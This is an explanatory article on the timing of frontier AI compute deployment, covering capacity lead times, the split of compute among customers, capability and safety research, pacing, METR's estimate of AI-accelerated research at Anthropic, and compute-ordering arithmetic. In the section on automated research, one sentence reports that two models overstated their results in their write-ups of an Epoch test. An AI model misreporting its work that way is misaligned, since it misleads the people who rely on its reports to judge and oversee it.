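# The Timing of Large-Scale AI Compute Deployment

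## The decisions that growing capacity forces

The timing of large-scale AI compute deployment is the question of when the companies that build advanced AI systems should order computing capacity, when they should start using it, and what they should use it for. Compute means both the work that specialised AI chips do and the stock of chips, data centres and electrical power available to do it. It is the main input to large AI models, and the leading developers' supply of it has grown several-fold a year. These developers have to keep revising how they use their chips, because a plan that fits this year's stock will be far too small for next year's.

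Analysts often measure compute in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 processors that would match a given stock of mixed chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the AI research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, up from roughly 100,000 two years earlier. Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had 1.2 million, though these estimates have wide margins of error. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five developers with the most compute together probably had less than half of the AI compute running worldwide at the time.

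### Three uses of the same chips

A frontier laboratory, one that builds the most capable models, uses compute in three ways. It serves customers by running finished models that answer questions, write code and do other paid work. It does capability research, which covers training stronger models and running experiments to improve how laboratories build them. It also does safety research, which aims to reduce the harm that models might do and includes alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) bases a model of AI regulation on this division because a chip busy with one use is unavailable for the other two.

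Inference means running a finished model, whether to serve customers or for a laboratory's own internal research. People often use the word to mean only serving customers.

The split of compute between research and customers varies by company and year. Epoch AI found from reported figures that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Anthropic's spending leans much further towards research. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $2.4 billion on computing for customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for future models, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), a report on its stock-market prospectus. Research therefore took about 80 percent of this spending, though spending is only a rough guide to how the chips were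 divided. Neither set of figures separates safety research from capability research, and the two are hard to distinguish anyway. Gan's scenario gives safety 5 percent of compute, capability research 50 percent and customers 45 percent, but those shares are assumptions.

A laboratory that postpones its next big training run can still continue most of its capability research. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports that the run that produces the released model takes less than half of the research budget. Most of the rest goes on experiments.

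Chips can largely be moved from one use to another. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool". But Gan also notes the filing's warning that if Anthropic's needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that suits them poorly. A cluster designed for training may not work well for serving customers.

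### Four decisions and who makes them

To say that a company is "scaling up" or "slowing down" runs together at least four decisions, which different people make on different clocks.

Deciding how much capacity to order requires planning furthest ahead. Anyone can rent a few chips immediately, but larger orders take longer to fill. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates a wait of about half a year for a purchase of chips worth up to $1 billion, one to two years for a $3 billion data centre, and two to three years for sites that cost $10 billion or more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a similar figure on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, saying that a data centre takes a year or two to build and reserve. The contracts extend much further into the future. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*,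 reports that Anthropic has committed $417 billion for capacity that starts in 2026 and 2027, on terms of one to 20 years, and at least another $125 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031.

A laboratory also depends on other companies to place such an order. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one build-out in which Anthropic agreed to lease more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips for five years. Investors led by the asset manager Apollo committed $34.5 billion of debt to buy the chips, and the chip supplier Broadcom promised to absorb part of the loss on $30 billion of it if Anthropic stopped paying. Companies set up at five sites borrowed a further $15.2 billion for the buildings before construction began, with Google guaranteeing part of the rent. Lenders, chip suppliers and site developers therefore all influence how much capacity exists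 in two years. The cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft do too, and their position is delicate because they supply Anthropic, invest in it, buy its products and compete with it for the same chips.

A laboratory decides for itself when to start a training run (one continuous use of compute to produce a new model), and it plans the date over a horizon of months. Waiting gives it better chips and methods but delays the model. The length of training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months no longer make economic sense, and it expects frontier systems to reach that limit around 2027.

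The laboratory, or its parent company if it has one, formally decides how to divide installed capacity among the three uses. The split can change quickly because it requires no construction. Google, for instance, puts about half of its machine-learning compute into its cloud business, which leaves the other half for DeepMind and everything else. According to Amodei, a company first chooses its total compute and has a target for the split, but customer demand then determines the actual split. In his stylised example, a company pays $100 billion a year for compute and plans to use half for customers and half for training. If customers want less than it planned for, the spare chips go to research and the company loses money. If they want more, research gets less and profits rise.

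The last decision is whether to hold back frontier development. Doing so deliberately is usually called pacing, which moderates how fast frontier capability advances without necessarily stopping it; a pause stops it for a period. Individual laboratories could pace themselves, but they seem reluctant to. Anthropic has written that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause frontier development, as R&D World reported in June 2026. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's prospectus to mean that it will pace only together with the industry. Governments could instead require pacing. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that the US government could impose it on American companies almost at once, though preparation would make it cheaper and more effective.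 The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, prefers a conditional form, in which officials set thresholds in advance for dangerous kinds of automated research and act only if a company crosses one.

A laboratory can be bold in ordering chips and cautious in training models, or the reverse. One laboratory could order every chip on offer but use them to sell access to its present model rather than train a stronger one. Another could order cautiously for fear of bankruptcy but put nearly all its compute into the next training run. An observer who looked only at the orders would think the first laboratory was more reckless.

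### What doubling does to a plan

Suppose the stock of compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario. A task that takes up half the stock today will take up an eighth of it a year later, because the stock will have quadrupled while the task still needs the same amount of compute. In general, if the stock doubles every *d* months, a task that needs a share *s* of it today will need a share *s* × 2^(−*t*/*d*) after *t* months.

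Six months is towards the fast end. Gan supports it with the long-run growth in compute used to train models, which is a different quantity from the stock a company has installed, though OpenAI's stock did grow at that pace in 2024 and 2025. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI puts growth in the capacity added each quarter at about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The arithmetic is less dramatic at those rates, but it runs the same way:

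| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size of stock after two years | Share needed after one year by a task that takes half today | Share needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 6 months | 16 times | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| 3 times | 7.6 months | 9 times | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| 2.5 times | 9.1 months | 6.25 times | 20% | 8% |

At the fastest of these rates, three quarters of the compute that a developer will have in a year is not yet installed, so a decision about today's chips covers only a small part of what will soon be available. At the same rate, a laboratory that keeps 5 percent of its compute on safety research will have twice as much compute on it after six months, without changing its policy. Errors in growth forecasts also compound. A company that orders compute two years ahead and expects its needs to quadruple each year plans for 16 times its present stock. If its needs only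 triple each year, it will need nine times its present stock and will have ordered nearly 80 percent too much.

The shrinking share holds only for a task of fixed size, such as reproducing a model that someone could have trained last year. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI, so staying at the frontier still takes as large a share of the stock as before. Progress also need not grow in proportion to compute. In Gan's model, quadrupling the compute given to research only doubles its speed, and even that doubling is an assumption of the scenario.

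### Capacity that is unbuilt, idle or moved

People who say the industry is "not using its compute fully" may mean any of three situations that have little in common.

The capacity may never have been built, perhaps because a laboratory ordered less than it could have, a lender refused, or a site is waiting for its power connection. This kind of restraint saves the money that the chips would have cost, but it is slow to undo, because a company that changes its mind must start a process that takes one to three years for a large site. Reports about unbuilt capacity also need some care. In spring 2026 a claim spread through the press that half of the US data-centre capacity planned for that year faced delay or cancellation. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks individual sites, dismissed it. Even if the claim was right, it grouped delays with cancellations, and a site that opens six months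 late is unbuilt capacity for only those six months.

Idle capacity is installed and powered but does no work. The owner can switch it back on almost at once, but the costs continue in the meantime because a laboratory owes much of the money in its cloud contracts whether or not it uses the chips. The amount of idle capacity is easy to overestimate. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million were in operation, depending on how long installation takes. The difference is mostly equipment on its way into service, which counts as unbuilt capacity until it has a powered building. Policy could also leave capacity idle. Under the strictest rule that the AI Futures Project considers, companies could use their compute only to serve outside customers, and any compute those customers did not want would go unused.

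Most often, though, compute that leaves one use goes to another. In May 2026 SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. According to an excerpt from SpaceX's filing reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month under an agreement that runs to May 2029, though either side can end it on 90 days' notice. xAI gave up a large part of its computing power, but the industry as a whole did not slow down. If chips within a laboratory move from capability research to serving customers, the frontier advances more slowly, but revenue rises and pays for the next order of chips. If they move to safety research, the laboratory forgoes that revenue but may learn how to make its next model less dangerous. In both cases it can move the chips back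 within weeks or months.

Hardware overhang is a long-standing worry in the field. *Hardware overhang*, an entry by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, applies the term to any situation in which people could divert large quantities of hardware to powerful AI systems as soon as the software exists. This includes chips that are serving customers as well as idle ones, but not chips that haven't been made.

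Three considerations recur when developers or governments make these decisions: competition, overhang and safety margins. Competition matters because a developer that waits uses up its lead, the number of months it could pause before its closest rival caught up. Overhang, in its broader sense, is the gap between the capability that available compute would allow and the capability developed so far. It matters because someone might later close the gap very fast, though how fast is disputed. A safety margin is the time or capacity that a developer keeps in reserve so that its knowledge of how to control a model stays ahead of what the model can do.

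## Forecasting capacity and capability

All of these decisions depend on forecasts of how much compute will be running at a given date and what models built with it will be able to do. Capacity is easier to forecast because most of the compute that will be running in a year is already on order or under construction. Capability forecasts have no such orders to draw on, and evidence published in November 2026 led some forecasters to move their predicted dates by years.

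### Counting chips, buildings and power

A chip adds to capacity only once it sits in a building with electricity. A forecaster therefore estimates the supply of chips and the supply of powered buildings separately, and takes the smaller:

usable capacity at date *t* = min(chips delivered by *t*, chips that powered buildings can run at *t*)

Suppose a laboratory will have received three million chips by the end of 2028 but its sites can power only two million. Its capacity is two million chips, and ordering more would not increase it. Both numbers depend on money committed earlier, one lead time before each chip or building comes into use.

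The supply of chips depends on fabs, the factories that make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made one to two million H100s in 2024, according to Epoch AI. A major upgrade to an existing fab takes about two years, largely because the Dutch company ASML needs 12 to 18 months to deliver the machines. A new cutting-edge fab takes four to five years, including permits. Fabs not yet started will therefore not affect a forecast for 2028.

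Electricity is harder to forecast because sites differ so much. xAI's Colossus needed around 300 megawatts, while a site with over a million chips needs more than a gigawatt. Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. Epoch AI optimistically assumes two to three years for plants that serve AI, because it expects strong demand to remove some of the past obstacles. Site construction times also vary widely. xAI finished the first Colossus cluster in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion site, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, will take four or five years. Applying an average to a single site can easily make a forecast wrong by a year.

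Spending figures are the most current data, but they are a poor guide to the number of chips. OpenAI's spending on compute rose by a factor of 2.2, from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to about $13 billion in mid-2025. Its stock of chips, measured in H100 equivalents, grew about fourfold a year over roughly the same period, partly because each dollar buys more computing every year. The newest spending figure is Anthropic's, about $12 billion in the first half of 2026.

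### Will longer lead times slow the growth?

In mid-2025 Epoch AI argued that compute growth would soon slow because larger orders have longer lead times. Its best guess was that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. Returns are too uncertain for investors to pay for a thousandfold increase at once, so they are more likely to fund one step, see what it earns and then fund the next. As lead times lengthen, investors must wait longer to see the results of each step.

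Longer lead times have a large effect over a decade. Epoch AI put OpenAI's compute stock at a little over $15 billion in 2025. If that stock grew by a factor of 2.2 each year, it would reach $1 trillion after log(1,000/15) ÷ log(2.2) ≈ 5.3 years, or around 2030. With the longer lead times, Epoch AI expects it to reach $1 trillion around 2035. The stock would then grow by an average factor of only about 1.5 each year, doubling about every 20 months.

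Epoch AI is less sure of the size of the effect than of its direction. It puts the wait at "around a year" per tenfold increase, but elsewhere in the same essay it treats eight months as the central figure and four months as plausible. It also allows that political will, early permits or automated construction could shorten the wait.

Growth has not slowed yet. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. In 2026, Anthropic signed its long contracts for future capacity, and lenders financed five of its sites, without waiting to see what the previous round would earn, which is not quite how the argument assumes investors behave. But the contracts cover so many years that their totals are a poor guide to how many chips will be running in 2028. Much of the capacity that opened in 2026 was also ordered one or two years earlier, when projects were smaller. If Epoch AI is right, the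 slowdown should appear in the sites due to open from about 2027.

A slowdown in the growth of a laboratory's total compute might not show up in its models straight away. Epoch AI thought that training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another one or two years if laboratories gave them a larger share of their compute. Laboratories would run out of room to increase that share between mid-2026 and mid-2027.

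### Chips delivered and chips running

Epoch AI estimates that 20 to 40 percent of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, or four to eight million H100 equivalents, were not yet running. When the stock of chips triples in a year, a short delay between sale and operation produces a gap of that size. The delay in years is log(1/*r*) ÷ log(3), where *r* is the share of chips in operation. This is about two and a half months if 80 percent are running and five and a half months if 60 percent are. Ordinary shipping and installation could account for most of that delay.

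A shortage of power would instead lengthen the delay each quarter, as more chips waited for data centres to be finished. At about a gigawatt per million chips, the missing four to eight million would need roughly four to eight gigawatts, or less if many are newer chips that do more work per watt. SemiAnalysis rejected the claim that half of the US data-centre capacity planned for 2026 faced delay or cancellation, which implied that the number of chips waiting would soon grow.

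Even a running chip does much less than its specification suggests. Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak that a job actually achieves, and Epoch AI assumes 30 percent in a sample calculation. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so 1,000 of them running for two months at 30 percent utilisation perform about 1.5 × 10^24 operations, near the scale of the run that produced the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Raising utilisation to 40 percent would add as much computing as buying a third more chips, without any construction. Utilisation is separate from vacancy, which is the share of data-centre space without a tenant. Colossus 1 counts as full because Anthropic rents all of it, regardless of how close its chips come to their theoretical peak.

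### One scale for many benchmarks

Forecasting capability requires a measure that stays useful for years. A single benchmark does not, because models soon reach the top score, so the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI fits a curve in which a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and it estimates both from all the results together. Old and new models can then be compared on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

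Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on this scale grew almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before. It dates the change to April 2024, roughly when laboratories began building reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and relying more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Since September 2024 the best score has risen about 14 points a year. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 a year later, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026. That 20-point gain is faster than the earlier rate, but one model does not establish a new trend. The uncertainty range for Gemini's score alone was 151.5 to 158.4, which is about half a year of progress at 14 points a year.

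Capabilities outside the index are harder to judge. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, one of four measures, based on WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. WeirdML V2 tasks give a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If so, some of the acceleration reflects what laboratories chose to train models on. Measurement is also getting harder, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) note in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

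### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

Kinniment and colleagues work at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. In autumn 2026 METR investigated inside Anthropic whether AI was speeding up its own development, and reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the report, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

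The main published measurement is the growth of AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which also covers unreleased models. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other defensible analyses of the same data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio dropped to 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR settled on "around twice" and would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

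METR inferred the cause of the current acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of it and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, although researchers spoke of "signs of life". It saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

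Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. The benchmarks are close to saturated and consist of well-specified tasks, so they may be a poor guide to performance on messier work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capability and safety, which would have been the first outside evidence on that split at any laboratory discussed here.

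The difference between "nearly twice" and "twice" matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at double the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the reason. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10 Anthropic declared the "factor of two" threshold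 met, citing expected rather than observed progress. The measurement alone could hardly have settled whether the threshold was met, because its interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8.

### What a doubling implies

If capability is advancing twice as fast, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, sets out the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Progress comes from training compute, growing at a rate *h*, and from better methods, growing at a rate *s*. If *h* stays the same and overall progress doubles, methods must improve *k* times as fast, where

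*h* + *ks* = 2(*h* + *s*), so *k* = 2 + *h*/*s*

Cotra puts *k* at about 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain. Better methods require both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of research is proportional to the square root of each. Speeding research up by a factor of *k* with the same experiment compute therefore requires *k*² times as much researchers' work, or four to nine times as much. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is consistent with this estimate, though people are not reliable judges of their own productivity.

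The square root in Gan's scenario corresponds to a research elasticity of one half. Research elasticity measures how strongly the speed of research responds to compute, and at one half, four times the compute doubles the speed. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses nearly the same value, 0.45, but reaches a less dramatic conclusion. He argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong reason to give them proportionally more compute for experiments. Once he counts that extra compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

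By a rough calculation, if work and experiment compute grow by the same factor, work accounts for 55 percent of the gain (measured in logarithms), and 55 percent of METR's 80 percent is 44 percent. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli's point concerns the whole research budget, most of which goes to experiments. He infers the proportional increase from Anthropic's incentives. If he is right, whoever controls the research budget has more influence over the pace than METR's figure suggests.

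The running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) raised a more damaging objection to the trend itself after METR's report, observing that the industry's acceleration in 2024 was really OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their growth rate roughly doubled, about as large an increase as OpenAI's. Each company may have sped up once, when it adopted reinforcement learning for reasoning on a large scale, and Anthropic may have done so later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too weak.

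The published data points do not settle this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could support a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos, but thinks the unreleased models rule that out. However, the pseudonymous writer dprkay redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data well. The explanations differ mainly in what they predict. A one-time change in training methods would leave AECI rising at roughly its present 29 points a year. If AI's help with research is driving the increase, that rate should keep rising as the models improve. METR may have seen evidence that decides between the explanations, but if so, that evidence has been redacted.

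### What OpenAI's loss record shows

Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict text. Researchers measure the result on text that they kept out of training:

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(each token, given the text before it)

Here *N* is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) and *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and many writers use the two terms almost interchangeably.

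In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, measured on text from its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the points. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural ones, perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 14 percent a year in the second.

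The change is surprising because scaling laws, empirical formulas that relate loss to compute, predict the opposite. They have the form loss = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−*α*), where *C* is training compute and *E* is a floor that no model can get below. If compute grows by the same percentage every year, the part of the loss above the floor also shrinks by a constant percentage, so the yearly fall gets smaller in absolute terms. A sevenfold increase must come from better methods, a sudden rise in compute or a fault in the data.

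All three have supporters. The LessWrong contributor gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI was catching up. On this account, the company failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then, around March 2026, released a model that its president described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The scores are compatible with this, since GPT-5.2 had barely improved on GPT-4, which was almost three years older. A backlog can produce a steep fall, but only until the company has worked through it.

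Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the scores may not be corrected for this. The change came well before February 2026, so it would distort the older part of the record more than the break. OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

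Even a perfect measurement of pretraining loss would not capture the gains from the reinforcement learning that follows. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At 14 points a year, that difference equals more than a year and a half of progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December and made the same general point. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on later training.

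Loss can also improve faster than test scores. On December 5, METR researchers suggested that models differ in how much they gain from writing more before they answer. This could explain why OpenAI's loss breaks its trend when the broader capability indices do not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. METR published this hypothesis in a research note that received less review than its full reports do.

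### Dates for automated research

The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 10, 2026 reports that all of its forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. Previously, even the forecaster with the earliest date gave only a 50 percent chance of its arriving before 2029. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. These forecasts are judgements based mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, so they are open to the same doubts as such estimates and do not independently confirm them.

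Small differences in the assumed present speed-up can move the forecast date a long way. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR simplified an earlier AI Futures model to eight parameters and got 99 percent automation of AI research in about 2032, according to METR's *Notes*. Cotra's deliberately naive extrapolation from the Anthropic figures, in which each speed-up produces the next, gives superintelligence within a year. The two forecasts use different milestones, but that alone would be unlikely to produce a gap of about five years.

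Some of the best evidence for later dates comes from asking models to do the inventive part of AI research. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether models could devise a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had not seen the human method and had thousands of dollars' worth of compute for experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still fell short, even though they already knew of the method.

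The Epoch test covered only one problem, and stronger models have come out since. Its result does not contradict METR, which also found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions unaided. Models can greatly speed up skilled researchers by writing code and running experiments while people still supply the ideas. The 2027 dates depend on models learning to supply the ideas too. The AI Futures Project expects this to follow soon, but the Epoch test suggests that models were still some way from it in October.

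The table below shows how a one-year error in these forecasts would affect each decision if compute grows by a factor of 2.5 to 4 each year.

| Decision | Forecasts it depends on | Effect of a one-year error |
|---|---|---|
| How much capacity to order | Chip supply, power and construction times, along with customer demand | If the whole build-out runs a year late, the laboratory has 25–40% of the compute it planned for. If its needs grow a year later than expected, it pays for 2.5 to 4 times what it can use. |
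| When to start a training run | The opening date of the next cluster and the rate at which methods improve | A laboratory that waited for the cluster must wait another year or train on the chips it has. A year was worth about 20 ECI points in 2026. |
| How to divide compute | The research elasticity and the date of automated research | If automation comes a year early, a laboratory that gives safety research a fixed share will have done at most 25–40% of the safety computing it planned to do by then. |
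| Whether to hold back | The current acceleration, the date of automated research and the lead over rivals | A rule due to start in 2028 comes too late if automation arrives in 2027. If automation arrives in 2029, developers bear the cost of the rule for an extra year. |

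## Ordering capacity before demand is known

A laboratory signs for compute long before it earns the revenue to pay for it. Large sites take a year or more to build, and the companies that build them want a tenant first. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Its promise to pay rent lets other companies borrow to build the sites. Anthropic's customers make few such promises. About 80 percent of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by use, according to Kahn, and many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice.

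Amodei calls this problem a "cone of uncertainty". Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning* (2025) reports that in December 2025 he did not know whether Anthropic's revenue the next year would be $20 billion or $50 billion, yet the company already had to decide how much compute it would need in 2027. The cone widens quickly. If the high estimate is 2.5 times the low one after one year, and growth in the second year is equally uncertain, the high estimate will be more than six times the low one after two years.

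Amodei gave an example in February 2026, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion and had been growing tenfold a year. At that rate, it would reach $100 billion after one more year and $1 trillion after two, in December 2027, enough to pay for $1 trillion of compute a year. Amodei said a company that ordered that much would go bankrupt even if its revenue reached $800 billion. At fivefold growth, revenue would be $10 billion × 5 × 5 = $250 billion, a quarter of the annual bill. If the tenfold growth came a year late, revenue would be $100 billion, a tenth of the annual bill. Because the contracts would run for years, Amodei counts the whole order as $5 trillion.

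The example is extreme because it assumes that the company spends all its revenue on compute and that nobody lends it money to get through a bad year. Amodei adds that chip makers could not fill such an order. But the same arithmetic applies to smaller orders. A company that expects its revenue to grow tenfold a year, but sees it grow fivefold, will have a quarter of the revenue it planned for after two years.

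Amodei is cautious mostly because customer demand is uncertain. He has a hunch that models equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center" are one or two years away. He is much less sure how soon trillions in revenue would follow, and gives a range of one to five years, though he doubts it would take five.

### How large an order should be

Operations researchers call the standard answer the newsvendor rule, after a seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Let *u* be the profit a company loses on each unit of compute it is short, and *o* the money it loses on each unit it cannot use. One more unit earns *u* if demand exceeds capacity and loses *o* if it does not. The company should keep adding units until the expected gain equals the expected loss, which happens at the capacity *Q* where

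P(demand ≤ *Q*) = *u* ÷ (*u* + *o*)

In Amodei's stylised example of the industry, $50 billion of compute used to serve customers supports $150 billion of revenue, or $3 for each dollar of compute. A company that orders a dollar too little therefore loses $2 of profit, and one that orders a dollar too much loses $1 if the surplus is worthless. The cost of ordering too little, divided by the sum of the two costs, is 2 ÷ (2 + 1), so the company should order enough to have a 67 percent chance of meeting all demand.

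The rule also requires probabilities, which Amodei did not give, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose the revenue customers would bring in after two years has a median of $250 billion, which corresponds to fivefold growth a year. Suppose it also follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), with tenfold growth a year at the 90th percentile. Growth of 2.5 times a year, which leads to $62.5 billion, is then at the 10th percentile. Meeting the median demand would take $83 billion of compute a year, but the amount to order under the rule is $133 billion because a shortage costs twice as much as a surplus.

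This answer takes no account of bankruptcy. If the company has no savings and no costs other than this compute, it fails whenever revenue is below $133 billion, which has a probability of 28 percent. Let *B* be the value that a bankruptcy destroys, and *h* the amount by which each extra dollar ordered raises the chance of one. The rule becomes

P(demand ≤ *Q*) = (*u* − *B* × *h*) ÷ (*u* + *o*)

If *B* is $500 billion, the best order falls to about $45 billion, a third of what the simple rule recommends.

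| How the company chooses its order | Compute ordered per year | Chance of meeting all demand | Chance that revenue does not cover the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts on tenfold growth | $333 billion | 90% | 60% |
| Follows the simple rule | $133 billion | 67% | 28% |
| Makes sure it could pay at the 10th percentile of demand | $63 billion | 40% | 10% |
| Counts bankruptcy as a $500 billion loss | $45 billion | 28% | 6% |

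The third row resembles Anthropic's stated practice. Amodei has said the company plans around growth near the 10th percentile so that it can still meet its obligations if demand is lower than expected, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). A company that plans this way expects to run short of compute more often than not.

A company with savings can order much more compute at the same risk. With $70 billion in cash, the company in this example could order $133 billion of compute and still face only a 10 percent chance of failing in that year. Income from other businesses has the same effect. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) lists the capital spending that the largest technology companies planned for 2026: $200 billion at Amazon, up to $185 billion at Alphabet and as much as $135 billion at Meta.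 These companies have large businesses outside AI, so a bad forecast would hurt them but not bankrupt them, and under the rule they should order more. They may order more boldly than Anthropic even if they are no more optimistic about AI.

### What a surplus really costs

If Anthropic orders more capacity than it needs, its contracts leave it with most of the cost. It must spend minimum amounts with Microsoft, Google and Amazon whether or not it uses the capacity, and it can end the agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). After an amendment in November, the three minimums totaled $276.2 billion, though Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

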